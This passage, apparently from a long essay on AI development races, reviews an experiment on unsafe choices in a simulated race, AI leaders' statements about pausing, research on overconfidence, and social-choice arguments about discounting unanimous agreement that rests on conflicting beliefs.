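*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a contest. Participants recruited online played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and the players split the prize if they tied.

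In each round, a player also earned 2.4 for choosing Unsafe against Safe, 2 if both chose Unsafe, 1 if both chose Safe, and 0.6 for choosing Safe against Unsafe. On their own, these payments form a deadlock. But each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of a setback, which could wipe out the earnings of anyone who won or tied. The risk was highest for a player who always chose Unsafe, at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

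The game depends on the maximum risk. Suppose each player makes the same choice in every round of a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against Safe | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 59 | 61 | 5 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 49 | 59 | 27 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12 | 59 | 7 | 5 | Stag hunt |

Participants often chose Unsafe in all three groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that participants' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. They found no significant evidence for either. They added the 10 percent group later, and their account of it is inconsistent. According to one chart's caption, this group chose Unsafe less often than the others, but the regression estimates and the discussion indicate that it chose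 Unsafe more often.

The other findings come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest finding is that, in one regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. A player who simply preferred racing would have had no reason to wait for the rival to start. The pattern looks more like self-defence or retaliation than enthusiasm for racing, though the analysis can't show that the rival's choice caused the player's.

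The evidence that falling behind drove unsafe choices is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the model instead estimated that players who were further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

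The experiment doesn't test whether mutual optimism makes people race. The players knew the risks, and the analysis includes no measure of how likely they thought they were to win. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody had to fear a disaster caused by their rival. But people often chose Unsafe even when both players would have earned far more by staying safe, which suggests that we should be cautious about concluding that rivals who race prefer racing to a mutual pause.

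### What developers say they want

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that he "would prefer that", but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote these remarks from a report in the publication Transformer and take them to suggest that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did.

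Taken most literally, Hassabis's answer means that he prefers a mutual pause even to racing while everyone else has stopped, as players in a stag hunt do. If he meant only that he would support a joint agreement, the game could still be a prisoner's dilemma, but not a deadlock. Amodei's concern about enforcement fits a prisoner's dilemma better, since players in a stag hunt need reassurance more than penalties. But he may have worried that others would cheat, not that Anthropic would want to. He also said that slowing down together would be better "for the world", which he could believe while expecting Anthropic to do worse.

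In September 2026 Amodei called for developers to pace the frontier, meaning to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. They also cite a July statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

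A side can support slower development and still reject a mutual pause. Suppose that slowing down would cut the risk in the worked race from 5 percent to 1 percent without changing anyone's chance of winning. A side that thought the odds were even would expect a payoff of 2.96 from the slower race, compared with −1.2 from the fast one and zero from a pause. A side that put its own chances at 80 percent would expect 6.52, compared with 2.22 and zero. Either side would sincerely support pacing but reject a pause. The September endorsements therefore show at most that these leaders would like a safer race than the current one.

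Even sincere-sounding support for a full pause would be weak evidence that a side prefers one to a race, because every side wants its rival to slow down. At a 5 percent risk, a side that puts its own chances of winning at 80 percent gets 4.5 if it races while its rival pauses, instead of 2.22 if both race. It therefore has reason to praise restraint if that might persuade the rival to stop. In the stag hunt, too, a side that has already decided to race benefits if its rival pauses. At a 10 percent risk, it loses 1 instead of 6.4. Public expressions of confidence may be no more reliable, since a developer that hopes to attract investors and staff has good reason to sound sure of winning.

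Support for binding rules should count for more. If a pause bound everyone equally, the confident side would give up the 2.22 it expects from the race. But it could still support such rules if it thought they would never pass, or that they would hurt its rivals more. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect established firms. Bueno de Mesquita says in the UChicago Harris article that firms may instead want common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Both motives are self-interested, but only wanting relief implies that a firm dislikes the race.

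On balance, these leaders' statements fit a coordination failure slightly better than a deadlock. The evidence would be stronger if a developer let outsiders inspect its unreleased models, because a firm that planned to race in secret would lose its head start. If a developer turned down a pause that it knew its rivals would keep, we could infer that it preferred racing alone to a mutual pause. We could infer that it preferred a mutual race to a mutual pause, as in a deadlock, only if it turned down a pause knowing that everyone would race otherwise. Even then, it might be overconfident about winning or just think that the risk of disaster was very low.

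## Do competitors really overrate their own chances?

The duel takes place only if each man puts his own chance of winning above 83 percent. The race in the worked example, with an agreed 5 percent risk of disaster, requires each side to put its own chance above about 61 percent. Researchers have looked for such beliefs in quizzes, war games and lawsuits, and they often find that people overrate themselves, but on hard tasks people tend to underrate themselves.

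Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too certain of one's beliefs. The duel requires the second kind. A general may overestimate how many tanks his factories can build and still expect to lose, if he overestimates the enemy's output by more.

### Entering a contest of skill

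In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999), groups of 12 to 16 students repeatedly decided whether to enter a market with room for only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. Students who stayed out neither gained nor lost money. The ranks were random in some rounds and in others depended on a quiz or a set of puzzles, which the students completed after making their decisions.

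Suppose the market has room for four. If nine students enter, five lose $10 each, which cancels out the $50 the other four share. Every further entrant costs the group another $10.

More students entered when skill determined the ranks, so the entrants as a group earned less. Camerer and Lovallo asked the students to forecast how many would enter. Most of those who entered the skill contests expected the entrants to lose money overall but expected to make money themselves, so underestimating the number of competitors probably doesn't explain the extra entry.

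These beliefs conflict in the same way as the duellists'. If ten students enter a market with room for four, their gains and losses add up to −$10 however they are ranked. The contest therefore fails the weights test with equal weights, and no shared belief about the ranking could make all ten expect to gain.

The losses were larger when Camerer and Lovallo had told people in advance that skill would affect their earnings. Such an invitation attracts people who think they are good at quizzes. Participants could have worked out that the others had accepted the same invitation, but they seem to have made too little allowance for this. Camerer and Lovallo call this mistake "reference group neglect".

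But an entry decision is only indirect evidence of what someone believes. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people like uncertain gambles on things they feel competent at, and that overconfidence plays no part in excess entry. They report an experiment that supports this, though they also find reference group neglect. If they are right, a student might enter a quiz contest at odds he would refuse in a lottery. The students' profit forecasts are harder to explain this way, because they concern expected earnings, not how much the students would enjoy competing.

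### When the task is hard

People tend to overrate themselves on easy tasks and underrate themselves on hard ones. Moore and Cain (2007), in *Overconfidence and underconfidence*, found that too many people entered contests based on easy tasks, at the expense of contests based on hard ones. In a separate experiment on starting firms, which Jason Collins describes in *Overconfidence*, too many participants entered an industry that looked easy to compete in, and too few entered one that looked difficult.

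The same thing happens when people estimate their chances against a single opponent. Windschitl and colleagues (2003), in *The Influence of Egocentrism and Focalism on People's Optimism in Competitions*, asked participants how likely they were to beat a fellow participant at trivia. Participants were too optimistic when the category was easy, such as current events, and too pessimistic when it was hard. A category's difficulty affects both players, so it gives neither an advantage, but people seem to think mostly about how well they would do.

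Part of this error can arise without vanity or wishful thinking. In Moore and Healy's *Bayesian Overconfidence*, it arises because people know more about their own performance than about anyone else's. Suppose everyone expects an average score of 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be so easy that everyone gets 8. A participant who is slightly unsure how she did might guess 7 for herself. She knows even less about the others, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, say 6. Everyone then thinks they have beaten the average by a point. If the quiz had been so hard that everyone got 2, she might have guessed 3 for herself and 4 for the others, and everyone would have thought they were below average.

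Two people with a common prior can therefore both expect to win an easy contest, as the steady-handed duellists did. They should become less confident once they learn more about each other. Moore and Small (2007) find that such effects shrink when people get accurate information about how others performed.

Underconfidence could also prevent a race that a shared belief would support. In the worked race at a 3 percent risk, a side prefers racing to a mutual pause only if it thinks its chance of winning is at least about 42 percent. Two sides that both expected even odds would therefore prefer to race. If the task looked so daunting that each side put its own chance at 40 percent, both would prefer the pause.

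### War games and security officials

In *Overconfidence in Wargames*, Johnson and colleagues (2006) had about 200 volunteers play leaders of fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before the game, each player predicted their rank among all the participants. On average they expected to finish in the better half, although the average rank has to be in the middle. Players who later attacked without provocation had made more optimistic predictions than the rest, and the most optimistic players tended to do worst.

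Confident players were more likely to start wars, which supports part of the theory of mutual optimism. But attacking may have hurt any player's results in the game, so the attackers' poor results do not by themselves show that they had misjudged their strength. Players also predicted their rank rather than their probability of winning, so we can't tell whether two opponents' estimates of their chances would have added up to enough to rule out a settlement.

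Professionals can be overconfident too, even though they may judge more carefully than volunteers in a game. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners in advanced military education programmes. The surveys were part of their courses, and the officials received individual feedback on their biases. They made 63,130 estimates of how likely various statements were to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time.

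In one experiment, Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to two such questions should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110 percent. Friedman suggests that this tendency to overestimate the likelihood of whatever statement people are asked about may contribute to mutual optimism in war. If each government asks its advisers only how likely their own side is to win, both may get estimates that are too high, even from advisers with no loyalty to either side.

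An excess of 10 percentage points is fairly small compared with what the examples require. The two sides' estimates of their own chances must add up to about 167 percent in the duel and about 121 percent in the worked race at a 5 percent risk. If both sides put their chance of winning at 55 percent, the highest risk at which both would want the race rises only from about 3.8 to 4.4 percent.

Excessive certainty could matter more. Suppose each side has some private evidence in its favour that justifies a 57 percent chance of winning. At a 5 percent risk, it should expect to lose 0.4 by racing. If it treats the evidence as the officials treated theirs and puts its chance at 90 percent, it expects to gain 3.36. But excessive certainty makes both sides optimistic only if both already think they are ahead, because a side that thinks it is behind would become too sure of losing.

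Friedman's officials answered quickly, and the questions were not about their own chances of winning. Forecasts made in real intelligence work may be less overconfident. Friedman cites a study by Mandel and Barnes in which 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit turned out to be underconfident. But experience with numbers does not seem to be enough to prevent overconfidence. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a finding that senior finance officers at US companies gave ranges they were 80 percent sure would contain the stock market's return, but the ranges contained it only 33 percent of the time.

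### Two readings of the same case

Lawsuits are the closest parallel to the duel, because researchers can give both sides the same information. The condition for going to trial is the same as for war, with damages in place of a disputed prize.

Suppose the plaintiff expects a judge to award her $50,000, the defendant expects an award of $30,000, and a trial would cost each of them $5,000. The plaintiff won't accept less than $45,000 and the defendant won't pay more than $35,000, so they go to trial. In general, if both care only about the money they expect to end up with, no settlement is possible when

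plaintiff's prediction − defendant's prediction > joint cost of a trial.

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff tested how such gaps arise. They randomly assigned 98 business students to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a $100,000 suit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew that the other had too. Each student then predicted the award of a judge who had read the same pages, and earned money or course credit for an accurate guess. The pairs had 30 minutes to settle, and each side owed $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they failed to settle, the judge's award applied. The outcome counted towards their grades.

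In the 39 pairs that settled, the plaintiff's and defendant's predictions of the judge's award initially differed by $6,562 on average. In the 10 pairs that did not settle, they differed by an average of $41,800, more than the $30,560 the judge actually awarded.

Based on the average fees that Babcock and colleagues report, a pair that never settled paid $50,000 in total. At the start, a pair with a gap of $41,800 could therefore have found terms that both preferred to waiting for the judge. After one failed exchange of offers, the fees already paid could not be recovered, and holding out to the end would cost the pair only another $40,000. That was less than the gap, so they could no longer settle unless at least one of them changed their prediction. A pair with a gap of $6,562 would have had room for a deal until the final exchange.

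Private information can't explain these gaps, because neither side had any about the case. The cause seems to be the role itself. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews an experiment in which some pairs learned their roles only after reading the evidence. Of those pairs, 6 percent failed to settle, compared with 28 percent of pairs who knew their roles from the start. People who already have a side seem to give more weight to the evidence that favours it. The paper also covers a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found a similar bias.

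In *Creating Convergence*, about half of the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap between the two sides' predictions was $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others, and only 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent. Because the pairs were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the exercise helped. Besides narrowing the gap, it may have made people more willing to compromise, since larger gaps went with slower settlement only in the pairs that didn't make the list.

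Telling people about the bias did not help. In earlier research by members of the same team, disputants who learned of it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. That belief gives each side an excuse to dismiss the other's confidence instead of learning from it. Friedman's officials responded better to a warning, perhaps because they had no side to defend. Those who spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants made more cautious and more accurate estimates, but their average score was still slightly worse than if they had answered 50 percent to every question.

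Practising lawyers probably overrate their chances too. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research found lawyers and law students overconfident on average when they represent a client. Results from real trials are harder to interpret. Advocate Magazine's *Predictably irrational* describes a 2008 study of California civil cases by Kiser, Asher and McShane, in which plaintiffs who went to trial would have done better to settle more than 60 percent of the time. But a plaintiff who turns down $100,000 for a 30 percent chance of $500,000 will do worse 70 percent of the time, even though the gamble is worth $150,000 on average before costs. So when a few awards are very large, the fact that most plaintiffs would have done better to settle is weak evidence that they were overconfident.

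### Who ends up competing

Active rivals can be overconfident even if people in general are not, because those who doubt their chances may never enter. Imagine 100 equally capable people considering founding laboratories, any two of whom would have even odds in a race. Ten put their chance of beating a rival at 80 percent, 20 put it at 65 percent, 40 at 50 percent, 20 at 35 percent and 10 at 20 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the group as a whole is not biased. Suppose that a person founds a laboratory only if she would prefer the race in the worked example to a mutual pause.

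| Risk of disaster | Chance of winning a founder needs | Number who enter | Average estimate among entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 90 | 53% |
| 3% | 42% | 70 | 59% |
| 5% | 61% | 30 | 70% |
| 7% | 79% | 10 | 80% |

At a 5 percent risk, any two of the laboratories have estimates of their own chances that add up to at least 130 percent, although before selection no laboratory's estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. When all entrants know the risk, more dangerous races have more overconfident entrants on average.

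Surveys of entrepreneurs fit this pattern. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) reports that 81 percent of 2,994 entrepreneurs put their own chance of success at 70 percent or more, and a third were certain they would succeed. Only 39 percent rated the chances of a business like theirs that highly. It is unlikely that so many of them really had better prospects than similar businesses, although the chances need not add up to 100 percent, because one firm can succeed without another failing.

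Selection can also keep out the people with the best chances. In the University of Alberta's *Study offers insight into why some people overestimate their abilities* (2021), Gerald Häubl, one of the researchers, says that underconfident people tended to be better than average at the tasks studied and overconfident people worse. He warns that capable people may never try a career because they wrongly think many others are better.

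Entrants may still be more capable than the people who stay out. A founder who has outperformed nearly everyone she studied and worked with has good reason to think she is exceptional. If she makes a mistake, it is forgetting that her rivals have also outperformed most of their peers. The quiz players in Camerer and Lovallo's experiment made the same kind of mistake.

Selection favors optimists only where entry is voluntary and people enter because they expect to win. A government can't choose whether to have rivals, and a company that joins a race only because others are already in it may be pessimistic about its chances.

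### What technology rivals believe

None of these studies measured how rival laboratories or governments rate their own chances of winning, and it isn't obvious which finding applies to them. Being the first to build a powerful new technology is hard, so they might underrate themselves. But a company whose recent projects have gone well may not find it hard. Its staff are also on one side of a contest, as the litigants were, and its founders may have joined the field because they were unusually optimistic. Rivals can correct some of their errors by studying each other's products, but only after those products are released.

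With more rivals, each must overrate its chances by more to want the race. If five equally capable companies competed in the worked race and only one could win, each would still need to put its chance of winning at 61 percent to prefer the race at a 5 percent risk, when its true chance would be 20 percent. The five estimates would add up to more than 300 percent. That is far more overestimation than Friedman's survey found, though the most confident founders may rate their chances that highly.

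Private forecasts would be better evidence than public statements. It would also help to ask each leader to divide 100 percentage points among the competitors and the possibility that nobody wins. Someone who gives their own company 70 points would then have to decide how few to give each rival.

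## Why should society discount agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs?

Suppose two rivals both want to race because each puts their own chance of winning at 80 percent. An onlooker may not know any better than they do who will win, but can still give less weight to their agreement than to an agreement to swap fruit, because beliefs can be mistaken in a way that tastes can't.

In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin thinks this difference between values and factual judgments limits what the Pareto principle can require. The principle's defenders hold that people are sovereign over their own values, so others should accept those values without scrutiny. Mongin thinks no kind of factual judgment deserves the same treatment, because logic and evidence can count against any such judgment.

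Two rivals can't both be right that they have an 80 percent chance of beating the other, so if they would agree to race only while both believe this, their agreement depends on at least one inaccurate belief. Society would not accept that belief as a reason to race if one rival offered it alone, and a contradictory belief from the other rival doesn't make it a better reason.

An onlooker who discounts an agreement because both rivals underestimate the risk of disaster has to know more about that risk than they do. When the rivals' beliefs about who will win contradict each other, he only has to add up their estimates of their own chances.

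Conflicting beliefs may also lower an observer's trust in both rivals. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) considers a decision maker whose experts hold different beliefs but all assign the same value to an option. Their disagreement may make her doubt the consensus and choose a safe option that every expert ranks lower.

Mongin also has an argument that applies even if nobody is wrong. An observer needs a reason to rank one option above another, and people's preference for it isn't enough, because a preference may express only a taste. A taste for books, for example, doesn't by itself entitle anybody to more libraries. So the observer has to look at people's reasons for their preferences, which are all he has to go on under the Pareto principle. If those reasons conflict, he needs a rule for choosing between them, and no such rule follows from everybody preferring the same option.

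### A panel of experts

In his 1968 textbook *Decision Analysis*, Howard Raiffa described a decision maker who asks a panel of experts how likely various events are and how good each outcome would be. Every expert may prefer one option even though their average probabilities and average utilities favour another. Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty* gives a version with two experts, two options and two states of the world.

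| | Chance of state 1 | X in state 1 | X in state 2 | Y in state 1 | Y in state 2 | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 20% | 10 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 70% | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Average | 45% | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

The last two figures in the bottom row come from the averaged probability and utilities. Both experts prefer Y, but the averages favour X. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Raiffa thought the decision maker should follow the averages.

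Averaging the experts' probabilities reverses the choice even without averaging their utilities, which would assume that a unit of Alice's utility equals a unit of Bob's. If both experts put the chance of state 1 at 45 percent, Alice expects 6.15 from X and 3.75 from Y, and Bob expects 5.85 from X and 5.15 from Y, so both prefer X. Alice prefers Y only if she puts the chance of state 1 below 25 percent, and Bob only if he puts it above 50 percent, so no shared belief could lead both to choose Y.

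Metschl doubts that the panel is quite like the duel. Society can form its own opinion of a duel, but Raiffa's decision maker has no opinion apart from those of the experts, so it's more awkward for her to overrule them. She also has to know their reasons before she can discount their agreement. Mongin imagines an insurer who can't find out his experts' probabilities and can only ask which policies they prefer. If Alice and Bob both told him "Y", he couldn't tell that their reasons conflicted.

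### Why no rule can respect every agreement

Replacing averaging with another rule would not generally let society respect unanimous choices such as the experts' choice of Y. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, considered a society that, like its members, maximises expected utility with one set of probabilities and one set of utilities. They proved that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, such a society generally cannot also prefer every option that everyone prefers.

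Alice, Bob and two states are enough to show why. The first step comes from Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that a society which respects unanimity must rank options by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. He assumed that everyone agreed on the probabilities, but the same result holds without this assumption if there are enough options to choose from. Society's value for an option is therefore

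a × Alice's expected utility + b × Bob's expected utility,

where a and b are fixed weights.

In this sum, society multiplies Alice's utility in state 1 by 0.2a and Bob's by 0.7b, because they give that state probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7. In state 2, it multiplies their utilities by 0.8a and 0.3b. If a and b are equal, Bob's utility counts 3.5 times as much as Alice's in state 1 but less than half as much in state 2. A society with a single set of utilities has to trade Alice's interests against Bob's at the same rate in both states. The two rates are equal only if Alice and Bob have the same probabilities, or if a or b is zero.

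If a is zero, society adopts Bob's probabilities and utilities, which makes him a dictator. Society then prefers whatever everyone prefers, because it shares Bob's preferences. But a stronger version of the Pareto principle also requires society to side with Alice when she prefers one option and Bob is indifferent. A society that copies Bob would be indifferent too, so even dictatorship violates the stronger version.

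The conflict disappears if Alice and Bob share beliefs or tastes. If they share beliefs, society can use those beliefs and add up their utilities. If they share tastes, it can use those tastes and average their beliefs.

In larger groups there are other exceptions. Suppose that two supporters of one side put its chance of winning at 30 and 70 percent, and two supporters of the other side put the first side's chance at 40 and 60 percent. Both camps average 50 percent, so society can adopt that figure, add up everyone's utilities and respect every unanimous preference. Mongin's theorems for larger groups rule out such cases by requiring people's beliefs or tastes to be independent, meaning that no one's can be built out of the others'. Rival camps' averages are unlikely to match in this way if each camp tends to overrate its own side.

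Society could also let its utilities depend on the state. Mongin shows that it can then respect every agreement by using the weighted sum, but we can no longer infer definite probabilities from its choices. The ethical problem seems more serious. Suppose two rivals each put their own chance of winning at 80 percent, and society gives them equal weight. It would multiply each side's utility by 0.8 if that side won and by 0.2 if it lost. It could therefore endorse their race only by caring four times as much about the winner as about the loser, whichever side won.

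Most writers respond to the theorems by giving up the Pareto principle, the requirement that society respect every unanimous preference. But as Mongin points out, the theorems show only that their assumptions can't all hold, and one could instead deny that society should maximise expected utility. The argument about conflicting reasons doesn't depend on how society makes its decisions. It also helps to explain the theorems, because their proofs apply the Pareto principle both to agreements that rest on shared reasons and to agreements that rest on opposed ones, and the proofs fail if the principle no longer covers the second kind.

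### Unanimity where people agree on the probabilities

Gilboa and colleagues restrict the Pareto principle to lotteries, which they define as options where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome, even if they disagree about other events. Under their condition, society must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are.

They assume that everyone maximises expected utility, including society, and that any event with a positive probability can be split into less likely ones. They then prove that the condition holds exactly when two things are true:

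- Society's probability for each event is a linear combination of its members' probabilities, with coefficients that add up to 1.
- Society's utility for each outcome is a linear combination of its members' utilities, up to a constant.

A linear combination multiplies each person's number by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results.

The proof begins with an event that everyone gives a probability of one half, and two outcomes, one of which society prefers. One option gives the preferred outcome if the event happens and the other outcome if it doesn't. A second option does the reverse. Every member is indifferent between the two options, so society must be too, which means it must also give the event a probability of one half.

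Next, suppose that Alice gives each of two events a probability of 20 percent and Bob gives each 70 percent, but society gives the first 30 percent and the second 50 percent. A theorem of Lyapunov's guarantees that, for any two events, some third event has a probability halfway between theirs for everyone at once. We can apply this to the first event happening and the second not happening. Alice's probability for the new event is halfway between 20 and 80 percent, and Bob's is halfway between 70 and 30 percent, so both give it 50 percent. But society's is halfway between 30 and 50 percent, or 40 percent, which the first step ruled out.

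So if every member considers two events equally likely, society must too. Society's probability for an event therefore depends only on its members' probabilities for that event. Lyapunov's theorem also covers points other than the halfway one, which makes this dependence linear. The coefficients add up to 1 because every member and society assign probability 1 to something happening. For the utilities, Gilboa and colleagues consider only lotteries whose probabilities everyone agrees on, so Harsanyi's theorem applies directly.

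The other half of the proof assumes that society's probabilities are such a combination. Society then agrees with its members on any probability they all share, so it ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too.

In Raiffa's problem, equal coefficients give the bottom row of the table, and society chooses X. If the coefficient on Bob's belief is between 0.1 and 0.6, society chooses X however it weighs the experts' tastes, as long as neither weight is negative and at least one is positive. But the theorem doesn't determine the coefficients, some of which could be zero or even negative. Gilboa and colleagues note that excluding dictatorship would require further conditions.

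### Agreement without conflicting beliefs

Even if everyone agrees on the probabilities, their agreement can be a poor guide. In Mongin's example, an urn holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer wants to know whether the total number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two).

Suppose that 10 percent of the balls are white and that both people have drawn a white one. Each thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other's ball is also white, so each puts the chance of an even total at 10 percent. Only someone with a white ball would give such a low figure, so the observer can infer that both drew white and that the total is certainly even. Averaging their probabilities would give 10 percent instead of the correct 100 percent.

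Mongin and Pivato call this problem complementary ignorance, because each person lacks what the other knows. They object that it affects the solution of Gilboa and colleagues, which requires society's belief to combine its members' beliefs. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a similar example about a horse race and notes that geometric averaging, which multiplies people's probabilities together, avoids the mistake. In the urn example, each person considers only two results possible, and white-white is the only result that both consider possible. Every other result has zero probability according to at least one person, so only white-white remains after multiplication.

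A race can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two laboratories in the worked race have even odds of winning, and a disaster will happen if both their systems have a hidden flaw but not otherwise. Each system has an independent 2 percent chance of a flaw, and each laboratory tests only its own. A laboratory that finds a flaw puts the risk of disaster at 2 percent and expects 1.92 from racing. One that finds no flaw puts the risk at zero and expects 4. Both want to race whatever they find, so neither learns anything from the other's willingness to race. If both find flaws, they agree on the odds of winning and on a 2 percent risk, but disaster is certain if they race, and each will lose 100.

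They could avoid this by sharing their risk estimates, since an estimate of 2 percent would reveal a flaw. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* points out that the problem vanishes if people can share what they know and have a common interest in doing so. Rivals facing a shared disaster have that interest, although a laboratory may still hide a flaw that would embarrass it. The paper also notes that beliefs may differ for reasons other than information, and sharing information won't remove those differences.

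Mongin thinks that unanimity can be spurious even when everyone knows exactly what will happen. In a second version of his bridge example, the bridge is certain to destroy the old way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. A group of cynics wants the old ways gone but dislikes the convenience, because people who become better off will demand more say in politics. A group of sentimentalists wants the convenience but also wants to keep the old ways. If each group values what it likes at 3 and what it dislikes at −1, both gain 2 from the bridge, so both want it. Mongin holds that the observer still has to decide whether each consequence is good or bad, and that the groups' agreement doesn't help with that decision.

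This seems to go too far. People who trade fruit also have opposite tastes, and few would respect their trade less for it. Metschl mentions the philosopher Isaac Levi's example of a Catholic and a communist who both prefer a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion to having no plan. If opposed values were enough to discredit an agreement, most political compromises would be suspect. The cynics and the sentimentalists each get what they expected from the bridge, but two rivals who are both confident of winning a race cannot both win. The argument from inaccurate beliefs covers fewer cases than Mongin's, but it is easier to defend.

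The line between beliefs and tastes isn't always clear, however. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin observes that people dislike a hole in the ozone layer because of what they believe about its effects, and that a fortune is worth little to someone who knows he will die tomorrow. Similarly, a side may value winning a race at 40 because it has false hopes for the technology. If society accepts the 40 as a taste, it accepts that error too. Mongin concedes that this weakens the case for treating unanimity about outcomes as beyond criticism, but he still considers it better founded than unanimity about uncertain options, which can also rest on errors about probabilities.

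### Autonomy and paternalism

Metschl notes that people might insist on their unanimous choice even when they know it comes from radically different beliefs and values. We generally let adults invest their savings in a doubtful business or climb dangerous mountains, and two rivals could ask for the same freedom.

Letting people do something is different from treating their agreement as proof that it is good. Gilboa and colleagues rely on this distinction when they decline to say that society should forbid the duel. Mongin draws a similar one between the Pareto principle and democratic sovereignty. Every voter might vote for the same candidate, though some prefer another and are voting tactically. The vote makes the winner a legitimate president, but it doesn't show that everyone preferred him. Two rivals may likewise have a right to race, and the onlooker can respect that right without counting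 their decision as evidence that the race is worthwhile. Their right is much weaker if a disaster would harm people who never agreed to the race.

An outsider can discount the rivals' agreement without having any opinion about who will win. This answers the related complaint that anyone who sets aside people's beliefs must be putting his own in their place. The outsider would need such an opinion to recommend a pause, but he could take it from the rivals. In the theorem of Gilboa and colleagues, society's belief comes entirely from its members' beliefs. Gilboa and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that if nobody could combine the preferences of a whole society, a ruling party or president might feel free to ignore minorities.

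Mongin and Pivato's approach is more open to the charge of paternalism. They distinguish between uncertainty where people agree about the probabilities and uncertainty where they disagree. In one of their solutions, society respects unanimous preferences that depend only on the first kind and forms its own probabilities for the second, which need not be related to anyone else's. This avoids both spurious unanimity and complementary ignorance, but it gives officials considerable room to impose their opinions. Averaging gives them less room, but in the urn example it commits them to an answer they can see is wrong. Officials who have good evidence of their own, or can work out what others must have seen, probably shouldn't be bound by an average. Averaging is easier to defend when officials know nothing that the rivals don't.

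### Could both rivals be reasonable?

Pivato and Tchouante call it a central tenet of Savage's theory that rational people may reasonably hold different beliefs. If two rivals have different priors and neither has made a mistake, it may seem unfair to discount their agreement because their beliefs conflict.

But a reasonable belief can still be inaccurate. Two careful forecasters may each have good grounds for giving their own side an 80 percent chance of winning, but at least one of those estimates is too high. The argument for discounting their agreement is about what society can safely rely on, so it doesn't depend on either forecaster being at fault.

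It is harder to reply if the contest has no objective probability, because then no belief about it can be inaccurate. But even someone who thinks both rivals' beliefs are equally legitimate can still object that, as a pair, the rivals do worse by racing than by pausing. In the worked race with an agreed 5 percent risk of disaster, their expected payoffs add up to −2.4 whichever side is ahead. This argument requires a way to compare the two sides' utilities. Equal weights are a natural choice when both have the same stakes, but rivals with very different stakes could reasonably dispute them.

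### Keeping unanimity without a single social belief

The impossibility theorems assume that society has one set of probabilities, so perhaps society could respect every agreement by not committing to a single set. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, examine a society that considers a range of probabilities plausible and prefers one option to another only if the first is better under every probability in the range. Its members may have their own ranges and form preferences in the same way.

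In one example, the French and British governments are judging a European climate policy. The French put the chance of 4°C of global warming under the policy at 10 to 50 percent, and the British put it at 40 to 60 percent. The European Commission can respect their unanimous preferences if it considers only figures between 40 and 50 percent, which both governments find plausible. If each government prefers an option at every figure in its own range, both prefer it at every figure the ranges share, so this kind of agreement can't depend on conflicting beliefs.

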